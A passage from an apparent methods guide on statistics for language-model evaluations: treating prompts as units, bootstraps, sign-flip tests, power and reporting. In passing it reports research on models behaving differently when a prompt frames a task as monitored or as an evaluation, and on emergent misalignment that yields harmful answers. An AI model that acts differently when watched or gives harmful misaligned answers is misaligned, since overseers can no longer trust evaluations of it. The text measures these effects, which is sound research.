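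Bouleimen and colleagues moved to a mixed model because separate regressions could not show whether repetition affected truth ratings more than, for example, importance ratings. A researcher can also make this comparison with averages, by subtracting the effect on importance from the effect on truth for each statement and testing the resulting 100 differences. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), which studied how language errors in a prompt affect a model's bias, compared models in this way. For each item, it calculated the change from the clean prompt to the one with errors, then compared those changes between two models.

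Lin recommends adding random slopes when the condition varies within prompts, unless the software fails to fit them. That exception is risky when each cell has several generations, because dropping the slope raises the false positive rate again. Even when the fit succeeds, the software can estimate a variance as exactly zero, which has the same effect as dropping the term. This happened in an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes, where the fitted model showed no clustering in data he had generated with clustering. With only a few prompts, an estimated slope variance of zero is often due to chance. In a balanced experiment, the researcher can avoid the problem by averaging the generations in each cell and using a paired t-test on the averages.

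### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. To respect shared prompts, each draw must take whole prompts:

1. Draw P prompts at random from the P in the study, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the generations of each drawn prompt, under both conditions.
3. Calculate the difference between the conditions.
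4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% confidence interval.

Resampling individual generations instead of prompts would treat the generations as independent, which is the same mistake as pooling them. The cluster bootstrap is useful for statistics whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as a ratio or a difference in medians.

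The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few prompts. For the six prompts, its interval runs from 0.58 to 1.17, about two-thirds as wide as the interval from the paired t-test. It is too narrow for two reasons. With P prompts, the variance across bootstrap samples is only (P − 1)/P of what it should be, and the percentiles don't allow for the uncertainty in that variance, whereas the t distribution does. Also, no bootstrap sample can have a mean difference below 0.5, the smallest difference among the six prompts. Lin therefore advises using the cluster bootstrap as a sensitivity check, not as the standard remedy for a small number of clusters.

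A test that takes the prompt as the unit also leaves out any variation the study didn't sample. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which compares models after different kinds of training, points out that resampling prompts can't show how much the results would change if the models were retrained. For some comparisons, its intervals also include the variance across models trained from several random seeds.

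### Flipping signs

A sign-flip test is a permutation test for paired data. It starts from the idea that if the condition has no effect, the labels A and B are interchangeable for each prompt. A prompt with a difference of +1.5 could just as easily have had −1.5. The test compares the observed mean difference with the means from other combinations of signs:

T = (1/P) × Σ εⱼdⱼ, where each εⱼ is +1 or −1

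The two-sided p-value is the share of sign combinations for which T is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Six prompts have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. All six observed differences are positive, so only the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed are this extreme. The p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

The paired t-test gives a much smaller p-value, 0.004, because it also assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. That assumption determines how rare a t of 5 would be, but six differences are too few to check it. The sign-flip test doesn't need normality, but it does need the differences to be distributed symmetrically around zero when there is no effect. It can therefore give a misleading p-value if the condition slightly lowers most scores and greatly raises a few.

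The two observed extremes are always among the combinations, so the p-value can't be smaller than 2/2^P:

| Number of prompts | Sign combinations | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

With five prompts, a two-sided sign-flip test can never reach 0.05, however large the effect and however many generations the researcher collects.

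This limit raises a question about the results of Helm and Priebe, who proposed a sign-flip test for their simulated shoppers. They average all the shoppers' responses to each paraphrase, then flip the signs of the paraphrase-level differences. When both messages described sneakers, the test gave false positives at most 8% of the time, far less often than the standard tests. They also report that with five paraphrases per message, it detected a difference between sneakers and boots up to 67% of the time, but an exact sign-flip test would never have detected one. Their software may have shuffled the labels of all ten paraphrases, which allows 252 divisions and p-values as low as 0.008, or it may have drawn so few random sign combinations that the estimated p-value sometimes fell below 0.05 by chance. The limit also contradicts their Theorem 3, under which the power approaches 100% for any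 number of paraphrases as the number of shoppers grows, because an exact test at the 5% level can never detect a difference with five or fewer paraphrases.

With more than about 20 prompts, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the software draws random ones. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* used 10,000 and calculated:

p = (c + 1) / (10,000 + 1)

Here c is the number of random combinations at least as extreme as the observed result. Adding 1 counts the observed result as one of the possibilities and prevents a p-value of zero, which can occur in Helm and Priebe's version. The smallest possible value is about 0.0001, and it means only that no random combination was as extreme as the observed result. Each item in that study had five generations for each of two orderings of the answer options, and the test flipped the whole item at once.

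To test whether conditions differ on a fixed set of prompts, the researcher can use a different permutation test, shuffling the condition labels among the generations of each prompt but never between prompts. A single prompt with five generations per condition allows 252 arrangements, so a two-sided p-value can be as low as 0.008. The result applies only to the prompts tested.

### When there are few prompts

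Cluster-robust standard errors and mixed models rely on having many clusters, which here are prompts, and generating more outputs per prompt does not make up for having few prompts. For the six-prompt difference, dividing by the uncorrected clustered standard error and using the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.00000004. Using the corrected standard error and the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom gives 0.004.

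Lin's guidance is that conventional cluster-robust standard errors may be too small with fewer than roughly 20 clusters, and that multilevel models likewise need about 20 for stable variance estimates. Lin warns that no single cutoff suits every study, because the safe number also depends on the intraclass correlation, the type of score and how evenly the scores are spread across clusters. For small numbers, Lin suggests two corrections as sensitivity analyses:

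- CR2 standard errors allow for the fact that each cluster pulls the fitted model toward itself, which makes its residuals too small. Analysts combine them with degrees of freedom estimated from the data. In a balanced crossed comparison of two conditions, the result is identical to the paired t-test.
- The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in the data and randomly flips the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together. In its usual form it has the same minimum p-values as the sign-flip test, so it can't rescue a study with five prompts.

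With fewer than five clusters, Lin considers every method highly unreliable.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt presents the task as an evaluation, using 840 trials but only 20 items. Because 20 items is borderline for cluster-robust standard errors, its main analysis was a paired Wilcoxon test on the items. It also used a cluster-robust regression to check whether instruction tuning changed the effect of the evaluation framing, and reported p-values of 0.050 for refusals and 0.025 for harm. Those p-values use the normal distribution. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom gives about 0.07 and 0.04 for the same statistics.

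### Advice on quitting smoking

Two recent studies use the prompt as the unit throughout. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) tested whether six commercial models give different users the same facts about quitting smoking. They wrote 12 personas, such as a 16-year-old student and a 40-year-old lung specialist, and had each ask the same four questions. They ran every combination of model, persona and question five times with no system prompt and five times with one that told the model to give every user the same core medical facts. This produced 2,880 responses, or 240 for each model in each condition.

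The paired t-tests for each model used 48 averages, each taken over the five repeats of one persona and question. The system prompt raised the number of facts mentioned, out of seven, by 1.41 for Claude Sonnet (95% interval 1.18 to 1.65) and lowered it by 0.88 for Grok 4.3. The change for Gemini 2.5 Flash (−0.13) was not significant.

Yousefi and colleagues don't report a test on individual responses, but their published rates are enough to calculate one for how often the models named prescription drugs:

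| Model | Without system prompt | With system prompt | Pooled Welch's test (240 and 240 responses) | Paired t-test (48 averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 82% | p = 0.004 | p = 0.12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 78% | p = 0.003 | p = 0.15 |

The paired tests do not show that the system prompt made GPT-5.5 name these drugs more often or Grok less often, though a pooled analysis would have found both effects. In this crossed design, pooling makes the evidence look too strong because the system prompt's effect depended heavily on the question. The prompt's instructions were to name the drugs in general but not to recommend them during pregnancy, and one of the four questions was about quitting while pregnant. On that question, the rate at which Grok named the drugs fell from 90% to 12%.

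The paired test on 48 averages may still give a p-value that is too small. The 48 combinations come from only 12 personas and four questions, and the 12 averages for the pregnancy question all share whatever is peculiar to it. The researcher could check whether the results hold for other personas asking the same four questions by averaging over the questions and testing the 12 differences. Checking whether they hold for other questions about smoking would leave only four differences, and a two-sided sign-flip test on four differences can't give a p-value below 0.125. Yousefi and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to the full range of questions about quitting.

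### Thousands of generations from eight prompts

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* investigates why a model trained on a narrow set of bad advice gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. It calculates nearly every statistic within prompts first and then across them, counting a prompt, its paraphrases and all their generations as one cluster. One experiment has 5,200 generations from eight prompts, another has 2,100 from 83, and a third has 670 from 52.

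The choice of unit affected the evidence that blocking certain weight changes during training helps prevent the problem. The study measured how much the model preferred harmful answers to harmless ones, using 195 pairs of answers to 75 prompts. With each pair as a unit, the block lowered this preference by 0.541 (one-sided p = 0.033). With each prompt as a unit, the estimated reduction was larger, at 0.647, but the one-sided p-value rose to 0.052. Two-sided p-values would be about twice as large, so the evidence is modest either way.

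In another experiment, the choice of unit determined whether the effect could be called negligible. The criterion, set in advance, was that the effect's 95% interval lie within 0.4 standard deviations of zero. The interval met this criterion when each pair of answers was a unit, but not when each prompt was. The reported conclusion was therefore only that the experiment had not found an effect.

The choice also changed some of the estimates. In one set of 700 generations, 50.4% of the answers were misaligned after the study excluded those close to the training topics. Averaging within prompts first gave 45.4%. The study's statistical appendix states that counting generations separately leaves the estimate unchanged, but this is true only when every prompt has the same number of generations. Here, eight standard prompts had 50 generations each and the other 75 had four, so the eight made up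 10% of the prompts but 57% of the generations. Earlier researchers had selected those eight because they revealed misalignment well. The 50.4% estimate mostly reflects them, while the 45.4% estimate gives all 83 prompts equal weight.

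## How many prompts and how many generations

The monitoring experiment used 400 ratings to cover 20 prompts, with ten generations per prompt in each condition. The same number of ratings could have covered 100 prompts with two generations per condition, or 200 prompts with one. The best split depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

For the average score under a single condition, let M be the variance of the prompts' true means (B + D in the earlier notation). With P prompts and R generations of each, the average has a variance of:

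M/P + W/(PR)

More generations shrink only the second term, so the variance can't fall below M/P. In Miller's example of true/false questions, where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, M is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, R answers multiply the variance by:

(1/12 + 1/(6R)) / (1/12 + 1/6) = (1 + 2/R) / 3

Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and ten cut it by 60%. Unlimited answers would cut it by two-thirds. With a fixed total of 200 answers, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for 200 questions answered once and 7.1 for 20 questions answered ten times.

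When the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score. This removes all generation noise, as averaging over unlimited generations would.

### What a prompt costs

If prompts were free, one generation of each would be best for estimating an average over similar prompts. But somebody has to write each prompt, check it and perhaps work out the right answer. If a prompt costs c_p and a generation costs c_g, including scoring, the study costs P(c_p + R × c_g). Multiplying this by the variance removes P:

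(M + W/R)(c_p + R × c_g) = M × c_p + W × c_g + R × M × c_g + W × c_p/R

Only the last two terms depend on R. One rises with R and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of generations per prompt:

R* = √(W × c_p / (M × c_g))

Zhou and colleagues apply this formula to their LeetCode problems, where W is about 0.28 times M. Repetition is worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a generation, and their choice of five runs would be optimal if it cost 88 times as much. A rough estimate of this ratio is good enough. If the ratio were 880, five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design would, and if it were 8.8, the interval would be 9% wider.

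In a crossed comparison, the difference between conditions has a variance of 2D/P + 2W/(PR), so the prompt-by-condition variance D replaces M. Each prompt also needs R generations under both conditions, which doubles the cost of repetition:

R* = √(W × c_p / (2D × c_g))

The earlier example had variances of 0.6 between prompts, 0.1 for prompt-by-condition effects and 0.3 within prompts. With these variances, if a prompt costs as much as 50 generations, the best number of generations per prompt is about five for estimating one condition's average and about nine in each condition for comparing two.

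A researcher needs at least two generations for some prompts to estimate W separately from the other variances. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, though they found that it gives only a rough estimate of how much more repetition would help.

Prompts don't all need the same number of generations. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, which divides the generations among questions in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's scores, estimated from a small first round. A question whose first scores all agree gets no more generations, which can bias its estimated pass rate. If a model passes a question 90% of the time, its first five answers are all passes 59% of the time, and the question then keeps a score of 100%. When the first answers include a failure, the extra generations pull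 the score back up toward 90%. The estimated pass rate could therefore average as high as 96%. Giving every question a second round of reasonable size reduces this bias.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method's intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

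### Why repetition helps comparisons more than single scores

Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for one model's pass rate by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Wang, who analyzed over 100,000 pairs of models, finds that averaging several answers per question can greatly increase power. The findings are compatible, mainly because Wang's is about paired comparisons rather than one model's score.

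Pairing removes the differences between easy and hard prompts, so generation noise makes up more of the remaining variance. With the variances above, unlimited generations per prompt would narrow the interval for one condition's average by 16%, since M is 0.7 and W is 0.3, but would halve the interval for the difference between two conditions, since D is only 0.1.

Wang illustrates this with HumanEval's 164 coding questions and models that pass about half of them. With one answer per question and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain can be larger for closely related models. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the choice of questions was about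 a sixth of that from generation noise.

Temperature also affects how much repeated generations help. On the coding test CRUXEval, Wang found that generation noise was the larger part of the paired variance at a temperature of 0.8, but question noise was larger at 0.2. The total was about the same, so lowering the temperature moved variance from the part that averaging over generations can reduce to the part that it can't. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3.

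The difficulty of the prompts also affects how much repetition helps. A pass/fail score has a within-prompt variance of 0.25 when the model passes half the time, and zero when it always passes or always fails. In Zhou and colleagues' data, most problems had five identical results, so repetition had little variance to average out. Wang finds that pass rates across questions roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's overall accuracy. Under that distribution W equals M, and unlimited repetition would narrow one model's interval by 29%, about twice Zhou and colleagues' median.

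Zhou and colleagues' data seem to fit Wang's finding. They estimate that a paired comparison of their two prompt templates, with 99 problems and five runs each, could detect a difference of about five points with 80% power. If that figure applies to a typical model, then with one run per problem, generation noise would have contributed several times as much variance as true differences between problems.

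More runs can't reduce variation from anything that stays the same in each one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* shows this with simulated ratings from LLM judges, measuring reliability as the share of variance in the final scores that reflects real differences between the rated responses. Running one judge five times with the same instructions raised this share only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings from two judges, each given two wordings of the instructions, produced 0.88. Similarly, when models simulate people, more simulated answers reduce the simulation noise but not the mismatch between the model and real respondents, so a very large sample can give a precise but wrong answer (*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, 2025).

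### Power with 20 and 100 prompts

For a crossed study analyzed with a paired t-test on prompt averages, the smallest difference that the test will detect 80% of the time is approximately:

2.8 × √(2(D + W/R) / P)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 20 prompts it rises to 2.95, because the t distribution has only 19 degrees of freedom. With the variances above, a single score has a standard deviation of 1, and the results are:

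| Generations per prompt and condition | 20 prompts: detectable difference | 20 prompts: power if the true difference is 0.2 | 100 prompts: detectable difference | 100 prompts: power if the true difference is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 16% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 32% | 0.16 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 38% | 0.14 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 46% | 0.13 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 48% | 0.13 | 99% |

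A study with 100 prompts and one generation per prompt in each condition can detect a smaller difference than a study with 20 prompts and any number of generations. With 400 ratings in all, the power to detect a difference of 0.2 is 38% with 20 prompts, 80% with 100 and 88% with 200.

If the number of prompts is fixed, a few more generations per prompt can still make much smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Correcting the covariance error noted earlier changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8.

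The variances must come from a pilot or from earlier data. D is the hardest to estimate because estimating it takes many prompts, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation with a larger D. If D were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the study with 20 prompts and ten generations would have only about 25% power to detect a difference of 0.2.

### Significant differences that don't matter

For the fixed-prompt question, the variance of the difference is 2W/(PR), which falls toward zero as the number of generations grows. With enough generations, almost any true difference on the tested prompts becomes statistically significant. In the example with 20 prompts, detecting a true difference of 0.01 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 2,350 generations per prompt in each condition, which is affordable for short answers from a cheap model. A true difference of exactly zero is unlikely, because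 adding a sentence to the system prompt changes the token probabilities at least slightly.

Ecologists have the same problem with computer simulations. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2013), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, point out that researchers can make the p-value as small as they like by running more simulations. They describe a study in which researchers ran about 24,000 simulations of a reef to compare three assumptions about how lobsters hunt. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, yet those researchers concluded that the choice of assumption made little difference.

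White and colleagues would not use p-values for simulations, partly because the programmer already knows that the settings differ. That argument is weaker for language models, because a researcher who adds a sentence about monitoring to the prompt knows that the input has changed but not whether the average rating will rise or fall. A test can help determine the direction, but the researcher then needs to consider the size of the difference separately.

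Wang gives an example in which model A has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so a one-point difference is too small to detect. About 375 answers per question would usually show that B is better. But if each model answered by majority vote over many samples, both would get every question right. Whether one percentage point matters depends on how people will use the model.

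*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* shows that a highly significant effect can be small. The study asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with ten differently written prompts and 100 responses per model to each prompt. The effect of the prompt on the number of ideas per response had an F of 165.74 and a p-value below 0.001, but the prompts explained only 4.22% of the variance. F was so large because each prompt had about 1,200 responses. With ten responses per model and prompt instead of 100, F would have been about 17, but the expected share of variance would have been the same.

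That F tests for differences between the prompts with these 12 models. To test for differences between the prompts with models in general, we can divide it by the F for the interaction between prompts and models, which was 38.80. This gives an F of 4.27 on 9 and 99 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0001, which is still strong evidence but far less extreme.

The prompts' effect on the number of ideas is negligible, as the study describes it, only when comparing across all 12 models. The models averaged from about 14 to more than 150 ideas per response, and these differences accounted for 51.25% of the variance. A user who has already chosen a model can ignore the differences between models. Within a single model, the prompts explained about 31% of the variance on average, including effects that differed from model to model. An effect's share of the variance therefore depends on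 what else varied in the study, as well as on the effect itself.

### Why Cohen's d can be misleading

Unlike a p-value, Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by a standard deviation) doesn't automatically become more extreme as the sample grows, but it depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses. In the experiment with six prompts, monitoring raised the average rating by 0.83 points:

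| Standard deviation used | Value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings in a condition, across prompts | 2.59 | 0.32 |
| Generations of the same prompt | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Differences between the prompt averages | 0.41 | 2.04 |

A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large, so the same difference could count as small or large. Those conventions come from research on people, who vary far more than repeated answers to one prompt. A d of 1.67 here means only that the difference is large compared with the randomness of the model's output.

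*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* measured this inflation by giving four models the materials from 14 psychology studies and collecting 1,000 responses per setup. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4.0 and the largest was 21.6. No effect exceeded 2.0 in the project that had repeated the studies with people. Most effect sizes shrank as the temperature rose.

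Giving a model more information about the people it simulates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,052 Americans with simulated versions of them. Simulations based only on demographics varied too little and exaggerated the effects of experiments. Adding interviews and survey answers closed 57% of the gap in variance and 46% of the gap in effect size.

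Low variance can also distort sample-size planning. Lin cites research in which a standard power formula, using statistics from model responses, greatly underestimated how many human participants a study would need. For studies of the models themselves, Lin advises basing the sample size on independent units such as distinct prompts.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

To show that two conditions are practically the same, a researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and runs an equivalence test. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the true difference is above the negative margin, and the other tests whether it is below the positive margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the difference is negligible by the chosen standard. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference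 lies within the margins.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the monitoring study has 100 prompts, with ten generations per prompt in each condition. The observed difference is 0.11, with a p-value of 0.03 from the paired t-test and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 0.19. The difference is statistically significant, but it is also negligible because the whole interval is within the margin.

With 20 prompts, the 90% interval extends about 0.197 on either side of the estimate, so the researcher could show equivalence only if the observed difference were within 0.003 of zero. Even unlimited generations from those prompts would raise that limit only to about 0.03. Showing that a change is harmless for similar prompts therefore usually takes many prompts.

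People easily underestimate how much data an equivalence test needs. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives an example with 123 model responses and 100 human responses per condition, and reports that TOST confirms equivalence within a margin of 0.02 at p < 0.01. But with the example's variance of about 0.04, the standard error of the difference between the model and human means is about 0.028, larger than the margin. Even if the two means were identical, the p-value would be about 0.24, and reaching 0.01 would take more than 1,100 responses from each source.

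### Adding generations until p falls below 0.05

Because generations are cheap, a researcher with a p-value of 0.08 may be tempted to collect another batch and test again. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, warn that repeating an ordinary test as data arrive, and stopping at the first significant result, inflates the false positive rate. For one prompt with no true difference between conditions, and a test after each of several large, equal batches, the rates are:

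| Number of tests | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

With no limit on the number of batches, the rate approaches 100%, because each new batch moves the t statistic up or down and it eventually crosses the threshold.

Adding generations to a fixed set of prompts inflates the false positive rate less for a paired t-test on the prompt averages. If the condition's true effect varies between prompts, t approaches a fixed value as the generation noise averages out. Adding new prompts after each test inflates the false positive rate as the table shows.

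The simplest solution is to fix the numbers of prompts and generations in advance. A researcher who wants to test the data once partway through can plan for it and use a significance threshold of about 0.029 for both the interim and final tests, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

Another option is an anytime-valid test, which remains correct whenever the researcher stops collecting data. In Zhou, Xie and Liu's version, the researcher starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each new observation. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy increases this wealth on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The paper's full method combines four such tests to decide whether an update to a model improved accuracy, worsened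 it or changed it by less than a chosen margin.

A researcher can also stop sampling when the estimate is precise enough, whatever the p-value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents such a method from the UK AI Security Institute. The method stops sampling an item once its estimate is precise or stable and keeps sampling the items that are still uncertain. In a test with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it used 57% to 97% fewer runs across nine settings and reached conclusions equivalent to those of the full evaluation. Stopping for precision can end sampling too early when a behavior is rare, because a few identical scores make the estimate look more precise than it is. The method therefore samples more cautiously when a model's success rate is close to zero.

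## What to report so that readers can judge the comparison

The six-prompt ratings gave a p-value of 0.58 in one analysis and 0.004 in another. Readers therefore need to know how researchers collected their scores and what they counted as independent, but many published studies leave out this information.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's recommendations describe this as the share that did any statistical testing, but the figure includes articles that gave uncertainty estimates without a test, so the share with a test may be lower. The figure is also approximate, because agreement across all the questions was only moderate when a second reviewer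 coded 46 of the articles.

How researchers choose their test questions affects whether their results can be generalized to similar prompts. In the review, about 39% of researchers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, and 17.1% drew at least some at random.

In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 56 stated how many times they had queried the model, so readers of the other 190 can't tell whether a result came from one generation or several. Of the 51 studies that reported repeating their queries, 42 explained how they combined the results and 28 measured how well the responses agreed. Only 68 of the 246 gave the exact model version. The number that reported temperature or another sampling setting is 41 in the paper's abstract and results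 table, but 34 in its text.

In software engineering, many researchers don't repeat their runs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 572 code benchmarks, 64.0% of which reported a single pass without controlling for randomness.

Neither Bean and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues report how often researchers treated generations from the same prompt as independent. Their figures show how much information is missing, but not how many published p-values are wrong.

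### What current guidelines ask for

Published guidance in four fields calls for reporting the model version and sampling settings such as temperature. Baltes and colleagues wrote their guidelines for software engineering, and Lin wrote for psychology. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues offer a checklist for behavioral science in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, and Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) offer one for medicine in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*.

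The reporting guidelines differ more on repeated generations. Feuerriegel and colleagues include the number of runs among the settings to report. Baltes and colleagues recommend repeating experiments and justifying the number of repetitions, either with a power analysis or by checking that the averages have stabilized. Gallifant and colleagues ask about the consistency of outputs but have no item for the number of generations per prompt.

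Neither checklist has an item for the unit of analysis. The one by Feuerriegel and colleagues also has no item for the statistical test or confidence intervals. They wanted a short list and used two rounds of expert ratings and votes to cut 29 candidate items to 14. The medical checklist is much longer, with 50 subitems, but lists statistical uncertainty only as a limitation to discuss.

Baltes and colleagues recommend statistical tests with effect sizes, and suggest the Mann–Whitney test or, for pass/fail scores, McNemar's test. But their statistical advice doesn't cover how to use these tests when each task has several runs. McNemar's test compares two models using one pair of results per task. A researcher who entered five runs of each task as five pairs would treat them as independent. Similarly, a power analysis that only sets the number of repetitions could justify hundreds of runs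 on a handful of tasks.

Lin's guidance is the most useful for repeated generations. Lin recommends reporting the unit of analysis, the method for handling clusters, the number of clusters, the intraclass correlation (ICC), the stopping rule and the treatment of multiple comparisons. The main omission from this minimum list is how much the effect of the condition varies between prompts.

Government bodies have given more general advice. NIST wants evaluators to use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. It also announced a separate draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and sought comments on it until March 31, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, that draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against overgeneralizing from benchmark results. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators,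 does not cover how to interpret results.

### A reporting list

The following list combines the useful parts of these guidelines with what readers need to check a t-test or an ANOVA:

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The question: these exact prompts, or similar prompts too | It determines which standard error is correct. |
| Numbers of prompts, wordings, generations per prompt and models | "400 responses" could mean 200 prompts with one generation per condition, or one prompt with 200. |
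| Crossed or nested design | Differences between easy and hard prompts cancel only in a crossed design. |
| Exact model version, sampling settings, dates, and whether each generation started a new conversation | Providers change their models, and settings affect the spread of scores. If a service doesn't let users set the temperature, the report should mention it. |
| Unit of analysis | It shows what the test treated as independent. |
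| Exact test and degrees of freedom | "A t-test" could be Student's, Welch's or paired, and the degrees of freedom help readers check the unit. |
| Difference between conditions, with a confidence interval | A p-value doesn't give the size of the difference. |
| Variance between prompts, within prompts, and in the effect of the condition | Readers can judge whether more prompts or more generations would help, and plan their own studies. |
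| Excluded responses and failed parses, by prompt and condition | Missing scores can create a difference or hide one. |
| Number of comparisons, including abandoned ones | The more comparisons researchers try, the more likely a false positive becomes. |
| What the researchers decided before seeing the results | A test chosen because it gave a small p-value is weaker evidence. |
| Every score, labeled by prompt and condition | Readers can run the analysis that suits their own question. |

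For a crossed comparison, researchers should report the between-prompt and prompt-by-condition variances separately, because the ICC combines them. In the earlier example with 20 prompts and ten generations each, the ICC of 0.7 came from a variance of 0.6 between prompts and 0.1 for prompt-by-condition effects. Swapping these two variances would leave the ICC at 0.7 but raise the pooled test's false positive rate for the prompt-population question from 9% to 43%.

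Variances can also show differences that averages don't. NIST compared two sets of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether logical statements are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, results for the same question were more consistent, but results varied more from question to question. Extra generations per question would therefore help less with the table problems than with the logic ones when estimating the average score on similar questions.

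Counts of missing scores let readers work out how much the exclusions could matter. Suppose 20 of the 200 monitored responses have no valid rating and the other 180 average 8.0. The true average would be 7.2 if every missing response deserved a 0, and 8.2 if every one deserved a 10. With that many missing ratings, a difference of 0.2 between conditions would be very uncertain. Gallifant and colleagues ask for the reasons for omitting data, and Feuerriegel and colleagues ask about filtering responses in the wrong format. Lin recommends keeping the complete outputs so that others can check for parsing errors.

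Sharing scores is especially important because a study may be impossible to repeat later. Baltes and colleagues cite an audit of 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of those had materials complete enough to run, and none of the original results could be fully reproduced. If the scores are public, readers can at least check the analysis once the model is no longer available. For the six-prompt experiment, the 12 averages and the within-prompt standard deviation are enough to reproduce all five p-values.

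### Using degrees of freedom to spot a pooled analysis

Just as the degrees of freedom in Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's ANOVA showed that they counted each debate once, degrees of freedom can show whether researchers pooled their generations. For two conditions, P prompts and R generations per prompt in each condition, the usual analyses have:

| Analysis | Degrees of freedom | 20 prompts, 10 generations | 6 prompts, 5 generations |
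|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test on prompt averages | P − 1 | 19 | 5 |
| Welch's test on prompt averages | Between P − 1 and 2P − 2 | 19 to 38 | 5 to 10 |
| Pooled Welch's test | Between PR − 1 and 2PR − 2 | 199 to 398 | 29 to 58 |
| Pooled Student's test | 2PR − 2 | 398 | 58 |
| Mixed model with random intercepts only | 2PR − P − 1 | 379 | 53 |
| Fixed-prompt test | 2P(R − 1) | 360 | 48 |

If researchers describe 20 prompts and report t(398) = 2.00, they pooled all 400 ratings. If they report t(19) = 2.00, they probably compared prompt averages. With three conditions, a repeated-measures ANOVA on the averages would have 2 and 38 degrees of freedom, and a pooled one-way ANOVA would have 2 and 597.

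When a paper reports t and p but not the degrees of freedom, readers can still estimate the degrees of freedom if they are small and the paper gives enough decimal places. For example, a t of 2.00 has a two-sided p-value of 0.060 with 19 degrees of freedom and 0.046 with 398.

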